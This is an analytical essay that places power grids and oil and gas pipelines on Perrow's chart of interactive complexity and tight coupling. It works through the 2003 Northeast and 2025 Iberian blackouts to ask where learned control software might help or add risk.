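# Machine-learning control of power grids and pipelines, judged by Perrow's theory of accidents

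## Perrow's chart and how grids and pipelines pass on a failure

Power grids and pipelines move energy over long distances under the supervision of a few control rooms. Operators there watch readings from thousands of remote sensors and adjust power plants, switches, pumps, compressors and valves. Automatic equipment helps them, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers have proposed, and some operators have piloted, learned controllers, which are software that instead learns its rule for choosing actions from data or simulated experience. Some learned controllers work in advisory mode, where the software recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Others act on the equipment directly, or would if installed.

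Engineers usually judge such software by how well it does its task. The best-known framework for considering its effects on the rest of the system comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984, Perrow charted technologies on two scales. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling is the absence of slack, delay or substitutes, so that one failure quickly causes others. Perrow argued that technologies that rate high on both will eventually have accidents that no amount of care can prevent. His chart includes power grids but not pipelines, so the position of pipelines has to be inferred from his definitions.

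### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures there. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse. Over half the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with saving the rest.

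Perrow defines a system accident, or normal accident, as one in which several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. He uses "normal" to describe the system, not how often such accidents happen, and notes that dying is normal for people although each person does it only once. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a foreseeable path. These accidents are far more common and can be just as deadly. A dam that gives way because part of it was weak is a component failure accident, however many people drown.

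The distinction matters to anyone who has to prove that a system is safe. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that standard risk analysis examines how each component might fail, one at a time. This catches a fair share of component failure accidents but is much less useful for system accidents, partly because failures can combine in so many ways. A system with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, about half a million pairs and about 166 million triples. That is too many to check by hand, and in some systems nobody can say how three given failures would combine.

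Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but two or more failures still interact unexpectedly (*Getting to Catastrophe*, 2012). He therefore excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where by his account managers had made large, avoidable mistakes. By the same definition, a large blackout is not necessarily a normal accident.

### The attributes behind each scale

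Perrow calls interactions complex when they fall outside the expected production sequence. They may be unintended, or they may have been designed so long ago, for such rare use, that the operators have forgotten them. One of his examples in *Normal Accidents* is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, warmed and flowed faster, then leaked past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Damage to the ship's bottom reached the engine room because the two were close together, not because a designer had linked them.

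Closeness is one of eight attributes that *Accidents, Normal* contrasts with their linear opposites. The right-hand column below gives an example of each from grids or pipelines.

| Complex system | Linear system | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Two power lines on the same row of towers |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several others) | Dedicated connections | One telephone link that carries readings from many substations |
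| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Gas-fired power plants that supply the electric compressors on their own gas line |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | A large transformer with no spare |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Generators that respond to a frequency their own output changes |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Pressure controllers at neighbouring pump stations |
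| Indirect information | Direct information | A leak that operators must infer from flow and pressure |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | A protective device with a wrong setting that nobody has noticed |

The last four rows matter most for software, because a new controller can add a feedback loop, interact with older controls, stand between operators and their instruments, or behave in ways its owners only partly understand, all without any change to the pipes or wires. According to SINTEF, even feedback that works well deserves attention, because controls that keep a system steady in normal operation can also hide the conditions pushing it towards trouble, so that the cause of an abnormal state is hard to find by the time the state becomes visible.

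For tight coupling Perrow borrowed a mechanical term. In the wording that the blog essay HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces from the book, it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". His list has six attributes:

- the process cannot wait;
- its steps come in a fixed order;
- only one method reaches the goal;
- supplies, equipment and staff have little slack;
- buffers and redundancies exist only where designers put them;
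- the same goes for substitutes.

When something breaks in a loosely coupled system, people can improvise, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on whatever the designers provided in advance.

Both scales are matters of degree. Perrow insisted that linear interactions predominate in every system, and that even a highly complex system has only a small number of complex interactions. The two scales are also probably not independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that when each part is tightly linked to many others, a change in one place spreads quickly to many places, which itself creates interactive complexity. If they are right, anything that tightens a grid's coupling also makes its interactions somewhat more complex.

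### Where power grids stand

The two scales divide the chart into four quadrants. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so its failures are easy to understand but very hard to stop. A university is complex and loosely coupled, since its parts affect each other in unplanned ways but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled.

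Perrow's chart places power grids among systems with linear interactions and tight coupling, according to a reader's transcription of *Normal Accidents* that lists the entries by quadrant. The same quadrant includes dams, rail transport, marine transport, airways and some continuous processing, such as drugs and bread. The transcriber warns that a list loses the chart's spatial information, so it doesn't show how close to the quadrant's border Perrow placed grids.

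Few people would dispute that power grids are tightly coupled. Brown (2018), in *Keeping the Lights On*, gives the usual reason, which is that people must consume electricity at the moment power plants produce it, because storing it has rarely been cheap enough. Batteries have since weakened that argument but not removed it. Power plants can also stand in for one another, which loosens the coupling a little. Dulac and colleagues disagree that grids are tightly coupled. An earlier group of researchers had cited utility grid management among the organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, and Dulac and colleagues reply that none of those systems was tightly coupled or interactively complex by Perrow's definitions. But their detailed cases are air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and a grid has nothing like the empty space that controllers keep between aircraft.

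"Linear" is the shakier half of the rating. *Cascading failures* (2003), an article in *The Electricity Journal*, lists four sources of difficulty with cascades, the sequences in which each failure overloads or disconnects further parts:

- gradual change alternates with sudden switching;
- the course of events depends on the starting state of the network, and there are a great many possible starting states;
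- the equations for power flow are nonlinear;
- nobody knows exactly how reliable the protective devices are, at what thresholds they will act, or which of them contain hidden failures, meaning faults that stay invisible until some other event calls on the device.

These do not all count equally against Perrow's rating. A power flow equation can be highly nonlinear in the mathematical sense, but if a computer can solve it in a second and an engineer expects the answer, the interaction is linear in Perrow's sense. Hidden failures count more against the rating because they are links that nobody planned and nobody can see. Teaching slides from a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) add that the laws coupling alternating-current networks are not intuitive. They define a complex system as one that no single person can account for in its entirety, a definition that a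 grid easily meets.

Perrow's ratings also shifted. The chart puts marine transport on the linear side and mining on the complex side, but *Accidents, Normal* lists marine transport among the complex, tightly coupled systems and mining among the linear ones. So it seems fair to conclude from the chart that grids are certainly tightly coupled and mostly linear, and to suspect that they are closer to the border with complex systems than dams are.

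### How a control room keeps a grid in balance

Operators in a grid control room monitor the network through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects sensor readings and carries commands to remote equipment. Several layers of control operate around it and differ mainly in speed. The times below are typical and vary from one grid to another.

| Layer | What it does | Typical time scale |
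|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Detect a fault and open circuit breakers, with no human decision | About a tenth of a second or less for a severe fault |
| Frequency regulation | Matches supply to demand so that frequency stays near 50 or 60 hertz | Plants and batteries respond within seconds; a central signal then corrects over minutes |
| SCADA | Brings in new readings and sends out commands | Every few seconds |
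| Operators | Interpret alarms, telephone colleagues, decide | Minutes |
| N-1 rule | Requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component | A computer repeats the check every few minutes; after a loss, operators have roughly half an hour to make the grid secure again |
| Dispatch | Sets how much each power plant or battery produces | Every five minutes to every hour |

By protecting equipment, the relays can also spread a failure. Physics Today's *What's wrong with the electric grid* describes two ways this happens. When the frequency strays too far, circuit breakers disconnect a generator, which leaves the remaining generators with more to supply. When lines already run close to capacity, a small shift in flows can trip one of them, which sends its power onto neighbouring lines and may trip those too. In November 1965, a single wrongly set device started such a chain, which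 blacked out nearly the same area of North America that went dark in August 2003.

After 1965 the industry set up regional councils to agree on standards, including the single-contingency requirement that engineers now call N-1. Under this rule, the outcome must be acceptable if any single component, such as a line or transformer, fails. In Perrow's terms, the rule is a defence against component failure accidents. Engineers also check some double failures they consider likely, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers. They do not check all half a million pairs, and a hidden failure may turn an apparent single loss into a pair that nobody checked.

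### Measuring coupling in seconds

Perrow gave his scales no units. A natural way to measure coupling is by how long one part's failure takes to affect the next, and how long the damage takes to become irreversible. A short formula gives these times for a grid that has just lost a large power plant.

Most generators are heavy machines that spin in step across the whole network. The NBER slides compare the grid to a shared rotating shaft. A sudden loss of supply in Atlanta changes the frequency in Albany, well over a thousand kilometres away, within a few seconds. When a plant drops out, demand stays the same at first, so the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls.

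Let S be the combined rating of the machines and H the number of seconds for which their stored rotation could supply that full rating. The stored energy is then H·S. Because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, losing one per cent of the energy costs only half a per cent of the speed, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from. For a loss of supply ΔP on a grid with normal frequency f0:

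initial fall in frequency = f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

A 50 Hz grid with 60 GVA of machines (a gigavolt-ampere is close to a gigawatt) and an inertia constant H of 4 seconds stores 240 gigajoules in the machines' rotation. A loss of 3 GW drains 3 gigajoules, or 1.25 per cent, in the first second. The machines' speed falls by half that percentage, 0.625 per cent, which lowers the frequency by about 0.31 Hz. If nothing responded, the frequency would be 1 Hz down after about 3 seconds. At around 49 Hz, many 50 Hz grids begin to cut off some customers automatically to keep the rest supplied.

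In practice, some equipment always responds to a drop in frequency. Batteries and plant controls raise output, and many motors draw less power as they slow. Physics Today puts this reduction in power draw at 1 GW for a 0.03 Hz drop on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering most of eastern North America. That grid is far larger than the one in the example, so the same shock changes its frequency much less. But no person takes part in the response during the first few seconds on either grid.

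Software that regulates frequency has to act directly, because an operator could not even read a recommendation in 3 seconds. Software that only makes recommendations suits slower work such as dispatch. Dispatch decisions also change how tightly the grid is coupled. Solar panels and most batteries have no heavy rotor tied to the grid's frequency, so a schedule that relies on them and shuts down conventional plants lowers the stored energy, unless the operator programs fast replacements. Halving the stored energy in the example doubles the rate at which frequency falls to about 0.63 Hz per second and cuts the time available from 3.2 seconds to 1.6.

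Some failures on a grid develop more slowly. An overloaded line heats up and sags over minutes, which gives operators a chance to redirect power before a relay acts or the wire touches something. How tightly a grid is coupled therefore depends on the failure. A short circuit affects other parts of the grid within milliseconds, the loss of a power plant within seconds, and a moderate overload within minutes.

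### Liquid pipelines and gas pipelines

A pipeline control room looks much like a grid's. Operators use SCADA to watch pressure, flow and temperature, and to run the pumps (for liquids) or compressors (for gas) spaced along the route. But the physics of a disturbance is quite different in a pipeline, and it also differs between liquid and gas.

Suppose a valve shuts on a line full of moving petrol. The petrol against the valve stops first, then the petrol behind it, and the boundary between stopped and moving liquid runs back upstream at the speed of sound in the pipe, roughly 1,000 metres per second. So each second another kilometre of petrol comes to a halt, and stopping that much mass takes a large force, which appears as pressure. With ρ for the density of the liquid, a for the wave speed and Δv for the change in flow speed:

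pressure surge = ρ·a·Δv

Suddenly stopping petrol that has a density of 750 kilograms per cubic metre and is flowing at 1 metre per second raises the pressure in the line by 750,000 pascals, or 7.5 bar. A line that was running within 5 bar of its limit would then exceed it. Friction weakens the pressure wave as it travels, but the wave still reaches a station 100 kilometres upstream about 100 seconds later.

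Closing the valve slowly does little to reduce the surge unless the closure takes longer than the wave needs to travel to the far end of the section and back, because no relief reaches the valve before then. The round trip takes 200 seconds over a 100-kilometre section, so a valve that closes in a minute still produces roughly the full surge. This is why liquid lines have relief valves and automatic pump shut-offs, and why the order in which operators stop pumps and close valves matters so much.

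Gas compresses, so a pipeline also stores it. Engineers call the gas inside the pipe linepack. A pipe 300 kilometres long and 1 metre across has a volume of about 236,000 cubic metres. Letting its average pressure fall by 10 bar releases roughly 2.4 million cubic metres of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. If the supply stops completely and customers draw 500,000 cubic metres an hour, that gas would last nearly five hours. The actual time will often be shorter, because pressure drops first at the far end, or longer, because a failed compressor seldom stops the flow altogether.

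The same pipe full of petrol has almost no such reserve. A 10 bar fall in pressure releases only about 0.13 per cent of the contents, or about 310 cubic metres, enough to sustain a flow of 1 metre per second for less than seven minutes.

### Placing pipelines on the chart

A system that Perrow did not analyse in detail can be classified by checking whether each of his attributes applies to it, as SINTEF's report does for a Norwegian railway. SINTEF found the railway tightly coupled, because trains on a collision course cannot swerve, and largely linear, because anyone who knows how the points are set can tell where a train will go. Applying the coupling attributes to the three networks here gives the following results.

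| Sign of tight coupling | Power grid | Liquid pipeline | Gas pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Seconds | Seconds to minutes for a surge; otherwise operators can stop the line and wait | Often hours |
| Fixed sequence | Strict for restarting after a blackout, flexible for dispatch | Batches of fuel arrive in the order they entered | Rarely matters, since gas from different suppliers mixes |
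| One method only | Plants can replace each other, major lines often cannot | Lorries and ships can carry part of the load | Other routes, where the network has them |
| Little slack | Reserve capacity that someone must pay for | Tanks at terminals | Linepack and underground storage |
| Buffers only by design | Mostly: reserves, relays, batteries | Mostly: relief valves and tanks | Partly: the pipe is a buffer by its nature |
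| Substitutes only by design | Spare transformers, if anyone bought them | Grades of fuel do not replace each other freely | Some power plants can burn oil instead |

A liquid pipeline is thus tightly coupled in its physical operation but much more loosely coupled in its supply to customers. Its pressure can reach a dangerous level in seconds, but a stopped line is usually safe, and customers can draw on stored liquid for a while. A grid has no comparable safe state, because a shutdown is itself the accident. Gas pipelines belong lower on the coupling scale than either, around the middle.

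All pipelines look fairly linear. Stations stand in a row, tens of kilometres apart, the flow goes one way, and engineers have understood the physics for more than a century. The weak point is indirect information, since much of the line lies underground and operators infer its condition from a limited number of instruments. SINTEF's other case, the blow-out at the Snorre A offshore platform, shows how indirect information can make a system that seems linear in normal operation complex in an emergency. The planners of the well work did not consider it particularly complex or dangerous. Once the crew had lost control of the well, they could not observe what was happening inside it and had to reason from vague symptoms, such as the absence of an expected rise in pressure.

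### Central control, local control and the complexity axis

Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. A complex system needs local control, because only the people close to an unusual combination of small failures can work out what is happening. *Accidents, Normal* concludes that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once, and offers no clear solution short of massive redesign.

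This dilemma doesn't arise for dams, grids and liquid pipelines as long as they stay linear, because central control suits them. They roughly have it already, with one control room, standard procedures, and relays or relief valves that carry out decisions engineers made years earlier. A learned controller that monitors the whole network and acts quickly would fit well. But if it added unexpected interactions, the system would move towards the nuclear plant's quadrant of Perrow's chart, where operators need to improvise but have no time to do so.

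The complexity scale therefore matters most in judging learned control. Grids are already near the tight end of the coupling scale, in large part because of physics that software cannot change, just as it cannot change the speed of sound in petrol. Control can still make a tight system somewhat tighter or looser, as the effect of dispatch on stored energy shows, but the system stays in the same half of the chart. A change in complexity can change the kind of accident to expect. *Study on developments in accident investigation methods*, written for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, similarly observes that the systems Perrow described in his book were all tightly coupled and differed only in their complexity.

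Machine-learning control could also move a system to a safer part of Perrow's chart. Perrow thought that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become more linear, more loosely coupled or both. His favourite example was air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow routes removed many unexpected encounters between aircraft. A learned controller would move a grid in the same direction if it gave operators a more direct view of the grid's condition or replaced several controls that interfere with one another.

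## The 2003 Northeast blackout and the 2025 Iberian blackout

Perrow rated grids as mostly linear, which implies that a failure should spread along paths engineers can foresee. That rating can be checked against two blackouts, one in the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 and the other in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Official investigators reconstructed both largely to the second and did not list machine learning among the causes of either. The blackouts are still relevant to machine-learning control because conventional software and automatic equipment played a large part in both, and because the timelines show how long anyone had to step in.

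The 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, and some places had no power for four days. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began in the part of Ohio where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional coordinator, MISO, was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's network. The lines to the south belonged to another utility, American Electric Power (AEP), which had a different coordinator, PJM.

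### Ohio before 16:05:57

The day was hot but not extreme, and demand on FirstEnergy's network stayed below its record. Some power plants were out of service, as is normal. FirstEnergy had also disconnected four or five capacitor banks, which help to hold voltage up, for routine inspection. Investigators later simulated the grid as it stood at 15:05 and found that it still met the N-1 rule, because it could survive any one of more than 800 possible losses. An hour later, its collapse could no longer be prevented.

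| Time | On the network | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's model of the grid stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie, shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check which further losses it could survive |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects | MISO's model still includes the line |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
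| 15:05:41 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:32:03 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same | MISO phones FirstEnergy four minutes later |
| 15:41:35 | The Star–South Canton line does the same | MISO's model works again; a FirstEnergy operator reports a computer fault |
| 15:39 to 16:05 | A dozen or so smaller lines fail | Nobody disconnects customers to relieve the rest |
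| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects the Sammis–Star line | |

FirstEnergy's operators depended on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its input buffers. At 14:41 the server that ran the program failed, and a standby server took over as designed. But the program was still stalled when it moved to the standby, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that its processes were running and thought they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians did not check with the operators.

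Most of the control system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. An operator who distrusted the alarms could have searched the screens by hand, although at times they took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. But the system had no way to warn operators that the alarm program itself had failed, so for over an hour they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

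MISO had a separate problem. Its state estimator, a program that calculates flows and voltages across the grid by fitting a limited set of readings to a mathematical model, failed at about 12:15 because the model included a line in Indiana that had gone out of service. The program normally ran automatically every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while correcting the model, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. By then the Stuart–Atlanta line had also gone out, which made the model wrong again, and MISO did not get a good solution until 15:41. According to the Task Force, the loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. It contributed to the blackout only by disabling the state estimator, which could have revealed the danger there.

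The investigators found that the Harding–Chamberlin line hit a tree that had grown into space FirstEnergy should have kept clear. The line was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, too little to make it sag excessively. Extra load did make the next lines hang lower, but they too failed within their emergency ratings, at 88 and 93 per cent. Popular accounts tend to blame heat for the tree contacts. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, a Scientific American article Minkel wrote five years later, describes a line that had softened under a high current before it brushed the trees. The difference matters for software because a controller can move power off an overloaded line but has no reason to move it off one that its data show to be loaded to less than half its rating.

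Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's operators kept receiving calls about problems on the grid. AEP called at 14:32 about a brief disconnection on Star–South Canton, a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, got the same answer, and decided that its evidence might be a "fluke". The Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes about voltage spikes, and on the last call warned that it was close to shutting down. A tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, and the operators could see power still flowing on that line. At 15:56 PJM called about an overload on Sammis–Star, which FirstEnergy could not confirm. FirstEnergy gave that line an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA, while AEP and both coordinators used 1,076 MVA. The investigators had not found out why the ratings differed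 by the time they reported.

The Task Force calculated that deliberately disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand in the Cleveland–Akron area before Sammis–Star went out could have averted the blackout. That was a little over a fifth of the area's demand, and about 2.4 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power in the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do it, but they had no automatic scheme for it and few switches they could open remotely, and for most of that hour they did not know they had an emergency. AEP and PJM were arranging a 350 MW cut in scheduled power sales, which would have done little to relieve the overloaded line.

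### Seven minutes after Sammis–Star

The relay that disconnected Sammis–Star was an impedance relay, which divides the voltage on a line by the current:

apparent impedance = V / I

A short circuit pulls voltage down and drives current up, so the impedance drops, and a closer fault makes it drop further. Engineers therefore divide the readings into zones. A reading that places the fault on the relay's own line, anywhere except near the far end, triggers the relay at once. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end, and the relay waits one or two seconds before acting on a reading there, as a backup in case another relay fails.

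But heavy load combined with low voltage also lowers V / I. Before the line went out, voltage at its Star end was 90.8 per cent of normal and the current was 120 per cent of the line's rating. The relay therefore measured about 76 per cent (0.908 / 1.2) of the impedance it would measure at normal voltage and rated current. That was low enough to fall inside zone 3, so the relay worked as its designers intended and disconnected a line that had no fault.

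Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays, or relays that engineers had set to behave like them, disconnected another thirteen important lines. For the first three minutes the grid stabilized after each loss. At 16:09:06 the East Lima–Fostoria line disconnected, and power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario towards Michigan and Ohio. By 16:10:45 the Northeast had split from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, with too little generation to meet its own demand. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

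The relay settings made the grid more tightly coupled than its physics required. The investigators estimated that, without these trips, an overloaded line might have lasted as long as 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One smaller line had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load for 20 minutes. A slower decline, lasting from 15 minutes to an hour, might have given operators time to recognise the problem and cut demand.

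The Task Force concludes that operators could do nothing in the time available after 16:05:57, but it is less consistent about automatic equipment. It rules out automatic action in one passage, yet suggests in another that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, if northern Ohio had installed it, might have acted by 16:09:06 and reduced or removed the overloads that spread the cascade.

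### Was 2003 a system accident?

Much of the event fits Perrow's definition of a component failure accident. Trees grew into lines, the lines disconnected, and their power moved to the remaining lines in amounts that an ordinary power flow program could have predicted. The Task Force listed seven violations of the industry's operating rules. FirstEnergy, for example, did not return its grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of losing Harding–Chamberlin. The remedies were familiar too. Minkel reports that the industry summed up the lessons as "trees, training and tools", and that Congress then moved to make the voluntary reliability standards enforceable by fines.

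The industry had no standard for clearing vegetation in 2003, and FirstEnergy's five-year trimming cycle was common practice, so its failure to keep trees away from its lines was not a simple case of rule-breaking. The practice was still poor, and the accident it led to was foreseeable.

The control rooms are harder to describe as linear. The stalled alarm program brought down its own backup, which is what Perrow means by a common-mode connection. A line with no electrical influence on Cleveland disabled the state estimator of the organisation monitoring Cleveland. The alarm and state estimator failures were unrelated, but they overlapped for almost an hour and a half, during which all three major lines went out. A standard N-1 study would not have caught this, because it covers only the loss of lines, transformers and power plants, not of alarm programs. Like the operators at Three Mile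 Island, those in Ohio trusted misleading signals, in this case an absence of alarms. They also doubted the callers who were right.

The electrical part of the 2003 blackout was mostly linear, and the information part was complex. On balance, it was a component failure accident that became huge because of a small system accident in the control rooms. It also fails Perrow's stricter 2012 test for a system accident, which requires that everyone was trying very hard to play safe. FirstEnergy had not done the studies needed to understand the Cleveland–Akron area's vulnerability, and its staff knew that the alarm program had failed before.

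Perrow returned to the subject in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), in a chapter on the national power grid that mainly criticised its organisation and regulation. He argued that deregulation and the concentration of the industry had made the grid more vulnerable, and his general remedy was to break up large concentrations of energy, people and corporate power. According to Physics Today, the former utility executive John Casazza had already predicted in 1998 that deregulation would increase the risk of blackouts.

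The evidence from 14 August supports this view only in part. Deregulation encouraged long-distance power sales, but the grid was secure at 15:05 with those sales under way, and Star–South Canton was mainly carrying power to local customers when it became overloaded. Neglected trees, training and software fit Perrow's complaint better, though a badly run utility could have neglected them under the old rules too. Minkel also quotes the engineer Paul Hines as saying that many researchers think cascades may be inherent in the grid's complexity, though Hines expected that better practice could make them rarer. If cascades are inherent, Perrow's 1984 rating of grids as linear somewhat understated their complexity, and his later emphasis on management doesn't fully explain why cascades happen.

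### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout developed much faster, and its cause was voltage that was too high. Alternating current carries reactive power as well as the active power that runs lights and motors. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it largely determines the voltage. Transmission lines both produce and consume it. For each phase of a line:

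net reactive power produced = B·V² − X·I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are properties of the line. When a line carries little current, the second term is small, so the line produces more reactive power than it consumes and pushes the voltage up. The higher voltage then makes the first term larger. Operators counter this by having power plants absorb reactive power or by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it.

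ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an investigation by a panel of 49 experts. Slides that accompany ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) date the first significant voltage swings to 10:30 that morning. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the same findings, describes two spells of oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22, when power swung rhythmically across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. This worked, but it also spread the power over more lines, each of which then carried less, and so it raised the voltage. Voltage was still within limits at 12:32. What followed took less than 90 seconds:

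- 12:32:00: Voltage starts rising in many places. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants slows down or disconnects for unknown reasons.
- 12:32:57: A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, which removes 355 MW.
- 12:33:16: Plants near Badajoz disconnect, which removes 727 MW.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: Plants in several provinces disconnect, which removes 928 MW.
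- 12:33:19: The Iberian grid begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:24: The last link to France disconnects.

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the others. After the voltage began to rise, operators had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and another 22 before the grid lost synchronism. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW. It also reports that the grid had met the N-1 rule that morning, as Ohio's had in 2003.

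### Why the Spanish voltage controls did not hold

Spain had several kinds of voltage control. None of them used machine learning, and several did less than the grid needed.

Most renewable plants followed the rules by running at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. These rules made the rise in voltage worse, because plants that cut their output also absorbed less reactive power. At a power factor of 0.98, for instance, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it generates, so a 500 MW cut in output would remove about 100 megavars of absorption.

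Conventional plants had to absorb reactive power as the grid operator required. The panel found that several large plants matched the required value less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond to a change, and a plant that fell short faced no penalty. Some owners appeared to have kept the manufacturer's default settings. According to slides from the EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at the University of Cambridge, only ten conventional plants were providing this kind of dynamic support, and few of them were in the south, where the cascade began.

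Operators switched shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected. They did not have time to connect the rest. According to pv magazine, they also could not see in real time how far the generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid needed.

Spain also left little margin between the highest voltage it allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Most of Europe limits its 400 kV grid to 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some had protection that acted at lower voltages than the rules permitted, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and grid operators could not observe or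 control most of them.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it was meant to counter falling frequency, and disconnecting customers does not reduce excess voltage. More inertia from rotating mass would not have saved the grid either, since Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism when the panel added inertia in its simulations.

### Interaction and blame in the Iberian case

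The Iberian blackout is the better candidate for a system accident. The fix for one problem helped to cause another, plants endangered their neighbours by protecting themselves, and the grid lost hundreds of megawatts in places that nobody was monitoring. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) simulated the cascade on a standard test network and traced how changes in line connections combined with a weak reactive response to undermine voltage control. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first event of its kind. It was also difficult to reconstruct, and Modern Power Systems reported about six months later that the panel was still missing data from Spanish companies.

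Parts of the Iberian blackout were foreseeable. According to the EPRG slides, the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Power Magazine notes that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and that the panel could amend two recommendations from that investigation. It was also known that operators controlled the reactors by hand, but people seem to have been surprised by how quickly the grid's components interacted once voltage began to climb.

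The parties still dispute who was to blame. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that it broke no rule in a way that could have caused the blackout, and points to oscillations, improper disconnections and inadequate voltage control by generators. According to pv magazine, the panel's findings spread responsibility across Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulations. The panel declined to assign liability. Each party can point to a real failure by another, which matters more for Perrow's question than their disagreement. The blackout was not a pure system accident either, because the chain of failures would have been much weaker if protection settings and plant controllers had all met the rules.

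### Which links software could have broken

| Link in the chain | What better software could have done |
|---|---|
| Stalled alarms, 2003 | A separate program could have tested the alarms every few seconds and warned the operators |
| MISO's outdated model, 2003 | Automatic updates of line status could have kept the state estimator working |
| Insecure grid after 15:05:41, 2003 | Routine checks could have found the danger within minutes and calculated how much demand to cut |
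| Zone 3 relays, 2003 | Better settings, or load shedding triggered by low voltage, might have slowed or stopped the cascade |
| Overgrown trees, 2003 | Nothing, from a control room |
| Side effects of damping the oscillations, 2025 | A look-ahead calculation could have warned that voltage margins were shrinking |
| Idle shunt reactors, 2025 | Automatic switching could have connected them without waiting for a person |
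| Plants with fixed power factors, 2025 | Their controllers could have responded to voltage, if the rules had asked for it |
| Wrong protection settings, 2025 | Software could have flagged suspicious disconnections beforehand, but owners would have had to correct the settings |
| Unmonitored rooftop solar, 2025 | Very little, without measurements or a means of control |

Hardly any of these remedies requires machine learning. It is simple to write a program that checks whether another program is still running, or a rule that connects a reactor when voltage passes a threshold. The panel recommended automatic control of reactors, and Red Eléctrica has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. Learned software is often attractive because it is fast, but before both cascades operators had time for conventional analysis, which takes minutes. They had an hour in Ohio, and in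 Spain they had about ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and the final rise in voltage. A faster calculation would have made a difference only in the last stage, when the software would have had to act on equipment directly. Learned emergency controllers are intended for that stage.

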